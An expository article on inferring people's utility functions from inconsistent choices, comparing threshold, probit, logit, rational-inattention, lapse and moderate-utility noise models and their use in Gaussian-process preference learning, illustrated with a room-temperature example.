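# Inferring human utility functions from noisy choices, and why the noise model matters

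## Utility, choice and error: the inference problem

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often have to infer what a person wants from a record of her choices. They usually assume that she has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each option, higher for the options she prefers, and they look for one that would explain the record. But someone who chooses A over B on Monday may choose B over A on Tuesday, and no utility function alone can explain both choices. The analyst therefore also needs a *noise model*, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each choice given the person's utilities. Two analysts who use different noise models can infer different utility functions from the same record, and the record may not be enough to determine which is right.

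The problem is about a century old. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, starts from the fact that one observer judges the same pair of weights or handwriting specimens differently on different occasions, and uses the spread of those fluctuations as the unit of measurement. In the 1950s Duncan Luce proposed a threshold below which a person notices no difference, and a noise model that is still in use. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on both men's work in the 1970s to predict how individuals travel. He recalls in Access Magazine that his team forecast that BART, San Francisco's new railway, would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. Evidently, a model of choice can get the total right while misjudging what people care about. McFadden adds that his team was to some extent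 right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once the trains ran.

### Alice and the room temperature

Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, use a simple example that illustrates most of the ideas. An experimenter offers Alice two room temperatures at a time, say 18 °C and 20 °C, and notes which she prefers. The *choice data* are the pairs and her pick from each. The example resembles applied work such as *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019), in which an office occupant answers "prefer warmer", "prefer cooler" or "satisfied", and a program estimates her "thermal utility function" from the answers. The aim is to have heating and cooling systems that suit the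 individual.

Alice's utility for 20 °C is u(20). If she never errs, she picks 20 over 18 exactly when u(20) is greater than u(18). For any finite list of temperatures, a utility function u with this property exists if her preferences meet two conditions. If she prefers 20 to 18, she must not also prefer 18 to 20. And if she does not prefer 20 to 19, or 19 to 18, she must not prefer 20 to 18.

If Alice never errs, her pairwise choices reveal only the order of her preferences. If she likes 20 degrees best, then 18, then 16, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 300, 2 and 1. Utility in this sense is *ordinal*, meaning that only the ranking matters. The ranking is enough to predict which of two temperatures she will choose, but not to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles, one between options with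 utilities 2 and 4, and the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average utility, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of all four options unchanged, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

*Cardinal* utility also gives meaning to the sizes of the differences. The classic way to measure it, developed by Frank Ramsey and by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose Alice is indifferent between 18 °C for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of 20 °C and a one-in-four chance of 16 °C. If she values lotteries by their average utility, her utility for 18 °C is three quarters of the way from her utility for 16 °C to her utility for 20 °C. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the numbers can't be compared between people. Alice and her neighbour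 might give identical answers to every such question even though she finds a cold room unbearable and he finds it mildly unpleasant.

Mistakes provide another way to estimate the distance in value between two options. If people err more often when two options are close in value, then the frequency of Alice's errors is evidence of how far apart she places them. If she never erred, her choices would not provide this evidence. To use it, the analyst needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how error depends on distance.

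### Why people contradict themselves

The perfectly rational chooser of economic theory has complete information, foresees every consequence and can solve any optimisation problem. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing her with a chooser who has only the information and computing power of real organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to him. *Bounded rationality* means choosing under limits of perception, time and computation. Alice cannot feel every difference in temperature, will not ponder a thermostat for an hour, and does not work out how she will feel by evening. Her contradictory choices can therefore come from options too close to tell apart, random mistakes or systematic bias.

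In *An investigation on humans' sensitivity to environmental temperature*, Battistel, Vilardi and colleagues (2023) had 26 people walk between four climate chambers kept within a degree of 24 °C and say whether each was warmer or colder than the last. Over 3,120 judgments, people were right 75% of the time at a difference of 0.38 °C and 95% of the time at 0.92 °C. If the same holds in a cooler room, Alice can certainly feel the difference between 18 °C and 20 °C. But she may feel a difference in temperature without feeling a difference in utility. For example, she may find one room too cool and the other too warm, and still be unable to say which she likes better. In one version of Benavoli and Azzimonti's example, Alice finds 15 °C and 19 °C indiscernible in this sense. The *discernment threshold*, written δ, is therefore the smallest difference in utility, rather than temperature, that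 a person can notice.

People make random mistakes even when perception is no obstacle, as when they change their choices between gambles whose prizes and odds are printed in plain figures. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *Noise in Cognition*, that people reverse about 25% of their choices on a second showing when the two gambles have similar expected values. The rate drops to 2.39% in one experiment and 5.48% in another when one gamble is at least as good as the other on every count and better on some. Individual experiments roughly agree with the 25% figure. Subjects in *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated their earlier choice in 70.8% of cases very near indifference, and those in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* did so in about 80% of repeated two-way choices. Sanborn and his co-authors attribute most of this variability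 to the mental computation itself, and less to the senses and to slips of the hand. The typical size of the variability in units of utility, whatever its origin, is called the *noise scale*, written σ.

Unlike random error, bias pushes choices in one direction. *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (Brown, Johnstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment in an office building over six weeks of winter. When the default setting was lowered by 1 °C, the temperature that employees chose fell by 0.38 °C on average. Nothing suggests that the new default changed which temperature anyone found comfortable, yet an analyst who read the settings as preferences would conclude that the staff had come to like a cooler office. The working-paper version adds that people who had adjusted their thermostats more readily before the experiment were less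 susceptible to the default, so the size of the bias varied from person to person.

Repeating a choice exposes random error but tends to hide bias. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* is based on the idea that if people play exactly the same game twice, a fixed influence should push them to the same answer both times, while random error makes the answers disagree. If the default always pulls Alice downward, she may therefore look perfectly consistent.

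People can make choices that seem contradictory without making an error. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's example, Alice has different favourite temperatures for exercise, work and relaxing, so she makes no mistake if she picks 18 degrees before a workout and 20 afterwards. An analyst whose data omit her activity will treat this difference as noise. People also change their minds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that preferences that conflict at different times do not prove inconsistency at any one time.

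### Bayes' rule with a fallible chooser

Bayes' rule says how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Applied to Alice, it reads

$$p(u \mid \text{choices}) = \frac{p(\text{choices} \mid u,\ \text{noise model}) \times p(u)}{p(\text{choices} \mid \text{noise model})}$$

p(u) is the *prior*, the probability the analyst assigns to each candidate utility function before seeing any choices. It can matter a good deal. The office system of 2019 has a prior that allows only utility functions with a single peak. That is sensible for most office workers, but it would be wrong if Alice had three favourite temperatures. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate after the analyst has seen the choices. The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

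The noise model enters through the remaining term, the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed choices under a given utility function and noise model. If the analyst assumes that Alice never errs, a record in which she picks 20 over 18 once and 18 over 20 once has probability zero under every utility function, and the rule requires dividing by zero. If the analyst allows for errors, the record has some probability under many utility functions, and the assumed kind of error determines how large each probability is.

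Suppose Alice chooses between 18 and 20 ten times and picks 20 seven times. One explanation is that she slightly prefers 20 and makes small errors, which are enough to change a close decision three times in ten. Another is that she strongly prefers 20 but chooses carelessly, making errors large enough to sometimes outweigh that preference. We can calculate how well each explanation fits by assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and measuring the utility gap and the noise scale in the same arbitrary units.

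| Utility gap, u(20) − u(18) | Noise scale σ | Chance of picking 20 on one trial | Chance of exactly 7 picks in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

If the analyst initially thought the four cases equally likely, Bayes' rule now gives about 39% to each of the top two, 23% to the bottom one and practically nothing to a large gap with little noise. After a thousand trials with 20 chosen about 69% of the time, the bottom case would also have practically no probability. The top two would still be equally likely, because they give the same probability to every possible record of choices between 18 and 20. For the same reason, if the analyst had started with different relative odds for those two cases, more of these trials would not change them.

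Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Under the normal curve, Alice's repeated choices identify the ratio of the gap to the noise scale but not the gap itself. Thurstone already saw a version of this difficulty when he noted that if every pair of specimens could have its own correlation between errors, each new equation would add an unknown and the problem would have no solution.

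For a single pair of temperatures, multiplying both the utility gap and the noise by five changes nothing observable, much like a change of units. The assumed noise scale matters when the analyst compares one choice with another. Suppose Alice chooses between 18 and 20 in the morning, when she is alert, and in the evening, half asleep, picks 21 over 23 in seven trials of ten, the same split as in the morning. An analyst who assumes the same noise scale all day will conclude that the two gaps are equal, while one who assumes that it doubles by evening will conclude that the second gap is twice the first, so they will infer different utility functions from the same twenty choices.

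### Assistants that learn from behaviour

An AI system that is meant to do what people want, without a full list of instructions, has to make this inference. Take a program that controls Alice's heating. If her seven picks in ten reflect a small gap in utility, keeping the room at 18 saves fuel and barely affects her comfort. If they reflect a large gap and careless answers, the same setting leaves her cold every day. The program's record of her choices is the same in both cases. Developers of large language models face the problem on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs and developers train the model on their judgments, using statistical techniques that Benavoli and Azzimonti describe as similar to their own.

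Researchers in the field treat the chooser's errors as important. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) holds that a system can generally assume no more than bounded rationality in the people it learns from, and represents this by either random noise or a limit of discernment. It distinguishes both from the case of a person who cannot decide because she has several conflicting utility functions, since paying closer attention would not help her decide. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls an accurate model of the human decision process, including its biases, critical for learning from feedback.

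*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much inference can depend on the assumed noise model. It considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, he can in general infer her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the rest. If he instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which her chance of taking an action rises with its value along a particular smooth curve, he can estimate her whole reward function, with an error bound that depends on how often she visits each situation. He can do this because, under the stronger assumption, how often she takes an inferior action indicates how inferior she thinks it is. People may not meet that assumption, since, as the paper notes, a learner would need a perfect estimate of every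 action's value to err in exactly the Boltzmann way.

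## How limited discernment and random error produce choices

Boltzmann rationality is one of several rules for turning utilities into choice probabilities. Each rule is based on a different explanation of why people err, and each allows some contradictions and forbids others. To compare them, suppose Alice's utilities for 16 °C, 18 °C and 20 °C are 0, 0.6 and 1.2.

### The discernment threshold

Economic theory usually assumes that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956) dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. His counterexample is a row of 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a sugar cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but most people have a preference between the first cup, which contains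 one cube, and the last, which contains five.

Under Luce's rule, Alice prefers x to y exactly when

$$u(x) > u(y) + \delta$$

where δ is her discernment threshold. If neither option beats the other by more than δ, she cannot tell which she prefers. Say δ is 1. She cannot tell 16 from 18, because the gap is only 0.6, and she cannot tell 18 from 20 for the same reason. Between 16 and 20 the gap is 1.2, so she prefers 20. "Cannot tell" is therefore not transitive, although preference still is: if x beats y by more than δ and y beats z by more than δ, then x beats z by more than 2δ. An analyst who reads "cannot tell" as "equally good" will conclude that all three temperatures have the same utility, and will then have no explanation for Alice's preference for 20 over 16.

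This rule is deterministic, so Alice gives the same answer every time. She never prefers the worse option, and she departs from perfect rationality only because she sometimes has no preference where a sharper observer would have one. Luce's general theory also lets the threshold vary with the level of utility, but a single δ is enough for most purposes.

### Guessing when an answer is compulsory

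Many experiments and most purchase records have no option for "cannot tell". Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate Alice's answers to the same 19 questions with and without that option. In the first simulation, which uses a threshold, she answers 17 questions and says that she cannot tell 15 °C from 19 °C, or 19 °C from 21 °C. In the second, she has to answer every question, subject to random error, and she gives the same 17 answers but gets those two pairs wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* concludes more generally that forcing a person to choose between options she cannot distinguish turns her lack of discernment into errors in the data.

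How often she errs depends on how she guesses. If she tosses a coin whenever the gap is δ or less, she is right half the time on all such questions and always right on the rest. Thurstone's model of 1927 replaces this sudden jump with a smooth curve. In its simplest version, Alice's impression of each option varies from moment to moment around its true utility. When she compares x with y, her impressions are u(x) + ε<sub>x</sub> and u(y) + ε<sub>y</sub>, where the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. She picks whichever impression is higher, so she picks x when

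$$\varepsilon_y - \varepsilon_x < u(x) - u(y)$$

The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, 2s². Its standard deviation is therefore √2 times s, and

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If σ denotes the noise in the whole comparison, as it did for Alice's ten choices between 18 and 20, then σ equals √2 s and the formula shortens to Φ(Δu/σ), where Δu is the utility gap. This is the *probit* rule.

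The factor √2 is easy to omit because authors use σ for both the noise on each option and the noise on the comparison. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give each option its own error of variance σ² but leave the factor out of the choice probability. They restore it in their later paper. The omission is harmless if the analyst estimates the noise and the utilities from the same choices, since the factor then changes only the unit. But if she takes σ from a study that measured the noise on each option and applies it to the whole comparison, every utility gap she infers will be 29% too small. If she instead treats noise measured on the comparison as the noise on each option, every gap will be 41% too large.

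Any pattern of choices is possible under the probit rule, though some are rare. If σ = 1 and Alice compares each pair of her three temperatures once, with fresh errors for each comparison, her choices will form a cycle about 13% of the time. For instance, she might choose 20 over 18, 18 over 16 and 16 over 20. This would never happen if she used a single impression of each temperature for all three comparisons. As σ shrinks towards zero, the cycles disappear and her choices approach those of a person who never errs.

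Psychologists often define the *just noticeable difference* as the difference that a person detects 75% of the time. Under the probit rule this is 0.67σ, an ordinary point on a smoothly rising curve. The climate-chamber experiment by Battistel and colleagues found a gradual rise of this sort, which counts against one sharp threshold shared by everybody. It is weaker evidence against sharp thresholds in individuals, because averaging the 26 participants would produce a smooth curve even if each had a different sharp threshold.

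### The logit rule

The *logit* rule has a similar curve and a simpler formula:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta u}}$$

Here β is the *rationality coefficient*. When β is zero, Alice chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect accuracy. Each additional unit of utility multiplies the odds in favour of x by e<sup>β</sup>. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the rule for pairs in 1952, so machine-learning researchers call it the Bradley-Terry model. Luce extended it to larger sets of options in 1959.

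It follows from the same story of fluctuating impressions if the errors have a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. Statisticians use the Gumbel distribution for the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century. The chance that a Gumbel error falls below t is exp(−e<sup>−βt</sup>). Suppose that the error on x happens to be t. Alice then picks x if the error on y falls below t + Δu, which has probability exp(−e<sup>−β(t+Δu)</sup>). To average this over all possible values of t, substitute w = e<sup>−βt</sup>:

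$$\int_0^\infty e^{-w}\, e^{-w e^{-\beta \Delta u}}\,dw = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \Delta u}}$$

The mathematics is neat, but Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why people's errors should follow an extreme value distribution, which is also used to model floods.

The table gives Alice's chance of choosing the better temperature under each rule. Since β and σ have different scales, the last row uses the β that makes the logit and probit probabilities equal at the smaller gap.

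| Rule | Gap of 0.6 (18 against 20) | Gap of 1.2 (16 against 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, δ = 1 | Cannot tell (50% if she tosses a coin) | 100% |
| Probit, σ = 1 | 72.6% | 88.5% |
| Logit, β = 1 | 64.6% | 76.9% |
| Logit, β = 1.62 | 72.6% | 87.5% |

The threshold rule is easy to tell from the others. Probit and logit, once matched, differ by only one percentage point at the larger gap, and Alice would have to repeat each comparison several thousand times for an experimenter to detect that. Luce showed that under the logit rule, circular choices are exactly as likely in one direction as in the other. With β = 1.62, Alice makes circular choices in each direction in 6.6% of rounds. Under the probit rule, she does so in 6.1% of rounds in one direction and 6.7% in the other, a difference that is also too small for a practical test.

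The two curves separate more clearly on easy questions. At a gap of 3, the probit chooser errs about once in 740 choices, and the matched logit chooser about once in 130. So an analyst who assumes the probit rule will treat a single wrong answer to a seemingly easy question as much stronger evidence that the question wasn't easy than an analyst who assumes the logit rule will.

### Errors that save attention

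In 2015 Matějka and McKay offered a different foundation for the logit rule, in which errors result from a sensible decision to save effort. Their chooser does not know what each option is worth to her. She can find out by asking questions, but every question takes effort. She decides what to investigate, and how much, by weighing the expected benefit of a better choice against the effort of getting answers. She stops before she is certain, so she sometimes picks the wrong option.

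Matějka and McKay measure the cost of information by the expected fall in *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, and charge λ for each unit. This is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would need on average if she chose them well. Her best strategy then leads her to pick option i with probability

$$P_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

where v<sub>i</sub> is the option's true value to her and p<sub>i</sub> is how often she would pick it on average, across all the situations she thinks possible. If the options look alike before she investigates, all the p<sub>i</sub> are equal and cancel out. What is left is the ordinary logit rule with β = 1/λ. A person for whom information is cheap will look highly rational.

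The ordinary logit rule can mislead when the options do not look alike beforehand. Suppose a hotel thermostat has two programmes, and Alice's experience of hotels leads her to keep the preset one 80% of the time. Tonight the preset programme is worse for her by 0.6. With λ = 1, the formula still gives a 69% chance that she keeps it. An analyst who applied the ordinary logit rule to many such nights would conclude that the preset programme was better by 0.79. Alice has made no mistake by her own standards, since checking would have taken more effort than it was worth to her.

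The costly-attention account also predicts different choices than random error does. If Alice knows in advance that one option is worse than another in every possible situation, she never chooses it, whereas a logit chooser sometimes will. She also treats duplicate options as a single option. Suppose she is equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that she knows is just as fast as the red one. The ordinary logit rule gives each option a third, so the train's share falls even though the new bus differs only in color. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960. Matějka and McKay's chooser treats the two buses as one, so the train keeps its half. In other cases, a new option can even raise the chance that she picks an old one, because it gives her a reason to investigate. That cannot happen if she adds random errors to fixed utilities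 and picks the highest total.

This derivation depends on using entropy to measure the cost of information, so it does not establish that people follow the logit rule. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that for any rule that adds random errors to utilities, including probit, there is some cost of information under which a rational person with limited attention would follow it. Believing that errors come from economising on attention therefore does not settle which rule to use.

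### Lapses

Some errors have nothing to do with the options. Alice's finger slips, she misreads the question, or she runs out of time and presses anything. A *lapse* model assumes that she answers at random with a fixed probability ℓ and follows her usual rule otherwise:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = (1-\ell)\,\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta u}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{\ell}{2}$$

Under the probit and logit rules, her accuracy approaches 100% as the gap grows. With lapses it never rises above 1 − ℓ/2, however large the gap, so very easy questions are the natural test for lapses. Moderately easy questions can be misleading, because at a gap of 3 a probit chooser who lapses 1.3% of the time makes as many errors as the matched logit chooser in the table. At a gap of 6, the logit chooser makes almost no errors, but the probit chooser still lapses 1.3% of the time.

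People make some errors on easy questions. If lapses caused all the reversals that Sanborn and colleagues report for pairs of gambles in which one was plainly better, the lapse rates in the two experiments would be about 2.4% and 5.6%. These are upper limits, because some of the gambles may have been close enough in value for ordinary error to cause reversals. The reversals are also evidence against the strict costly-attention account, under which people make no errors once they know that one gamble is worse in every respect. A defender could reply that noticing this also takes attention.

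Even a small lapse rate can greatly change what an analyst infers from a choice. Under the probit rule with σ = 1, a wrong choice at a gap of 5 has a probability of about three in ten million. An analyst who assumes this rule and sees one such choice will conclude that the gap was much smaller, or that Alice is much noisier than her other answers suggest. With a lapse rate of 2%, the same choice has a probability of one in a hundred, and the analyst can attribute it to a lapse.

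### Options that are hard to compare

Under the probit and logit rules, with or without lapses, the chance of an error depends only on the utility gap. Economists call this noise *Fechnerian*, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. A plainer name is *common-shape noise*, because the error in the comparison has the same distribution for every pair of options.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an old example that shows what is wrong with common-shape noise. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child immediately chooses it over the plain bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. This is impossible under common-shape noise. If the child is equally likely to choose the plain bicycle or the pony, the two must have the same utility. The bicycle with the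 bell then exceeds both by the same amount, so the child should choose it over the pony as readily as over the plain bicycle.

The remedy is to let the noise grow with the difference between the options. In the *moderate utility* model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976,

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = F\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{d(x,y)}\right)$$

F is any rising curve that treats the two options symmetrically, such as the normal or logistic curve, and d measures how dissimilar the options are. d must behave like a distance, so going from x to z through y cannot be shorter than going directly. If d is the same for every pair, the model reduces to common-shape noise. Otherwise it is a form of *varying noise*, which statisticians call heteroscedastic.

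Thurstone's idea of fluctuating impressions may explain the variation. If something distorts Alice's impressions of two bicycles in the same way, the errors largely cancel when she compares the bicycles. If each option's error has standard deviation s and the two errors have correlation r, the noise in the comparison has standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)). This is 1.41s when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.63s when their correlation is 0.8.

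Experimenters can test for common-shape noise from choice frequencies for three options, without knowing anyone's utilities. Suppose Alice chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. *Weak* transitivity requires her to choose A over C at least half the time, *moderate* transitivity more than 60% of the time (the lower of the two figures), and *strong* transitivity more than 80% (the higher). Common-shape noise implies strong transitivity, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. He and Natenzon prove that moderate transitivity holds exactly when some version of the moderate utility model fits the frequencies.

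People often violate strong transitivity. In the 1960s, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one that resembled it, but only 67% of the time against the one that did not. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so under strong transitivity they should have picked the larger one at least 85% of the time in both cases.

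Because area is measurable, this experiment also shows how large an error the wrong noise model can cause. The two pairs had the same difference in area, but an analyst who had only the 85% and the 67%, and who assumed the same normal noise for both pairs, would conclude that the first difference was 2.4 times the second. Noise 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar pair would explain the result. So would a correlation of 0.82 between the errors on the similar pair, if the errors on the dissimilar pair were uncorrelated.

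Choices between gambles show the same pattern. In an experiment by Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer, 21 Caltech students chose between simple lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until each student was about equally likely to choose either, then introduced a third lottery that was plainly better than the safer one. Students chose the third lottery over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. Female túngara frogs, choosing mates by their calls, also violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity. A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, which He and Natenzon cite, found that violations of strong transitivity are frequent, while weak and moderate transitivity usually hold.

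So there is good evidence that noise varies from pair to pair, and any rule with a single σ or β will lead to wrong inferences from some choices. Although the moderate utility model leaves d otherwise free, requiring it to be a distance rules out many patterns of choice. If Alice chooses A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, weak transitivity would let her choose A over C only 51% of the time, whereas moderate transitivity requires at least 95%. He and Natenzon count the possible rankings of choice probabilities from highest to lowest. The moderate condition allows two thirds of the rankings that the weak one allows with three options, and fewer than one in 17 with five.

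A violation of weak transitivity would be a sign of something other than noise around a single utility function. Suppose Alice ranks 16 °C above 18 above 20 when she exercises, 18 above 20 above 16 when she works, and 20 above 16 above 18 when she relaxes, and that she spends equal time on each activity. If the record omits her activity, she will appear to choose 16 over 18, 18 over 20, and 20 over 16, each two thirds of the time. Neither a threshold nor any of the error curves can produce those frequencies from one set of utilities, even if the noise differs for every pair.

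## Learning a whole utility function with a Gaussian process

The rules in the previous section give the probability of a choice when the utilities are known. An analyst has the choices and wants to infer the utilities, including those of temperatures that Alice never compared. To do this, the analyst must assume something about how Alice's utilities at different temperatures are related. A *Gaussian process* is a convenient way to state such an assumption. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of options are jointly normal.

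Chu and Ghahramani's *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005) proposed using a Gaussian process as the prior for a utility function, with a likelihood for pairwise choices. In 2011, Neil Houlsby and colleagues showed that this task is equivalent to a standard classification problem. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial builds on both works. Its models for temperatures and similar objects use the same kind of prior and differ mainly in the likelihood, so comparing them shows how each noise model affects the result.

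### What the prior assumes

Before seeing any choices, the analyst usually gives every temperature an expected utility of zero. She then picks a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that states the covariance between the utilities of x and x′. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The variance τ² sets how widely utilities spread around zero, and the *lengthscale* ℓ sets how quickly utility can change with temperature. In their first experiment, Benavoli and Azzimonti use a variance of 1 and a lengthscale of 1.5 °C. The utilities of temperatures one degree apart then have a correlation of 0.80, two degrees apart 0.41, and five degrees apart almost zero. If the analyst learned that u(20) was 1, she would expect u(19) to be 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.60, and her estimate of u(15) would hardly change.

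Alice's choices concern gaps between utilities, and the kernel also ties gaps together:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[u(x)-u(y),\ u(x')-u(y')\big] = k(x,x') + k(y,y') - k(x,y') - k(y,x')$$

This is the *preference kernel* of Houlsby and colleagues, which lets an answer about one pair count as evidence about another. Suppose Alice never errs and picks 20 over 18. If the gap for another pair has correlation ρ with the gap for this pair, the probability that the other gap is also positive is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. The table applies this formula to two pairs she has not compared.

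| Lengthscale | Probability that she prefers 21 to 18 | Probability that she prefers 12 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 67% | 50% |
| 1.5 °C | 84% | 50% |
| 10 °C | 97% | 59% |

With the shortest lengthscale, the utilities of neighbouring temperatures are almost independent. The 67% arises only because both pairs include 18, and Alice's choice of 20 over 18 is some evidence that 18 is bad. Smoothness accounts for the rise to 84%. With a lengthscale of 10 °C, utility is nearly a straight line over a few degrees, and Alice's answer about 20 and 18 even affects the estimate for 12 and 10. Such a long lengthscale would flatten the three separate peaks in her utility function in the tutorial, though it would be reasonable if she simply liked warmth.

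The analyst can use the data to set the lengthscale, by picking the value that maximizes the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed choices averaged over all the functions in the prior. The marginal likelihood is low for a very long lengthscale because few of its functions bend enough to fit the choices, and low for a very short one because it allows so many different functions that most fit poorly. This procedure doesn't help if the true utility function has a feature that the kernel rules out or makes very unlikely, such as a sudden jump.

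A *linear* kernel is more restrictive. It allows only utility functions that rise or fall at a constant rate, so Alice's favourite temperature would have to be the hottest or the coldest on offer. Benavoli and Azzimonti compare the two kernels on real choices between train, plane, bus and car for journeys in the Montreal–Toronto corridor. They take 679 choices by travellers with the same income, fit each model to 70% of the choices and test it on the rest. Over ten random splits, the linear kernel predicts 84% of choices correctly and the squared-exponential kernel 90%. Both models use probit noise, so the improvement comes from the shape of the utility function. An analyst using the linear kernel would have to treat some choices as errors that a curved utility function explains.

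### Choices without errors

A graph with u(18) on the horizontal axis and u(20) on the vertical axis shows how a choice changes the prior. The prior is an oval cloud centred on zero. If Alice never errs and picks 20 over 18, every point below the diagonal has a likelihood of zero, and every point above it has a likelihood of one. The posterior is therefore the half of the cloud above the diagonal, scaled up so that its total probability is one. With more temperatures the graph has more dimensions, and each answer makes another flat cut through the cloud. Statisticians call the result a *truncated normal* distribution.

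The averages of the posterior distribution have no simple formula, so the analyst estimates them from random samples. One method is to draw functions from the prior and discard those that disagree with any answer, but if each of 19 answers ruled out half of the remaining functions, only one draw in 524,288 would survive. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a faster method called *linear elliptical slice sampling*. It starts from one function that fits all the answers and draws a second from the prior. Blends of the two functions form an ellipse, and algebra gives the arc on which every answer still holds. The program picks a random point on that arc and repeats from there, so it never discards a draw.

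The samples cover only the utilities at temperatures in the data. To predict the utility at another temperature, say 18 °C, the analyst uses the kernel, which implies a normal distribution for that utility given sampled utilities at, say, 19 and 20 °C. She draws a utility from the resulting distribution for each sample, so her predictions include her uncertainty about the utilities at the temperatures in the data.

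In the experiment, Alice answers 19 questions about whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25 °C, and none of the questions includes 17 or 18. After 60,000 samples, the posterior for u(20) − u(18) has substantial probability on both sides of zero, so it is unclear which of the two temperatures she prefers. After 40 comparisons, the probability that she prefers 20 is close to 1, although she has never compared the two directly. This matches the utility function that produced the data.

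The learned curve's heights are less reliable than its ranking. Error-free choices reveal only an order, so the sizes of the gaps between heights come from the prior. In another example, from Benavoli and colleagues' paper on the off-switch game, a program learns how much butter someone likes in her risotto. After 30 error-free preferences, the learned curve ranks the recipes in the same order as the true curve but has a somewhat different shape.

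The graph also shows why a single contradiction breaks this model. A pick of 20 over 18 removes everything below the diagonal, and a pick of 18 over 20 removes everything above it, so nothing is left. A cycle of any length has the same effect, even if it comes from one mistake in a thousand answers.

A slip that creates no cycle may do more harm, because nothing alerts the analyst to it. In the previous section's simulation with random errors, Alice wrongly picks 15 over 19 and 21 over 19. Those two answers form no cycle with her 17 correct ones, so the error-free model would accept all 19 answers and give two false rankings a probability of 100%.

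### "Cannot tell" answers

Luce's threshold rule changes the geometry only slightly. If the analyst measures utility in units of δ, the threshold becomes 1. A pick of 20 over 18 then restricts the utilities to the region where u(20) exceeds u(18) by more than 1, which lies above a line parallel to the diagonal. The answer "cannot tell" restricts them to a band around the diagonal, where the two utilities differ by at most 1. The posterior is still a truncated normal distribution, so the same sampling method works.

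These bands can carry information that a forced choice does not. In the simulation with a threshold of 0.025, Alice picks 20 over 21 but cannot tell 19 from 21. The utility of 20 is therefore more than one threshold above that of 21, while the utility of 19 is at most one threshold above it, so she prefers 20 to 19 even though she never compared them. Without a threshold, she would have picked both 20 and 19 over 21, and those choices would not show which of the two she prefers.

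This may help to explain why 19 answers are enough for the threshold model to give a high probability that Alice prefers 20 to 18, whereas the error-free model left the question open. After 40 answers that probability is close to 1, and Alice very probably cannot tell 13 from 18. Contradictory picks leave an empty region in the threshold model too.

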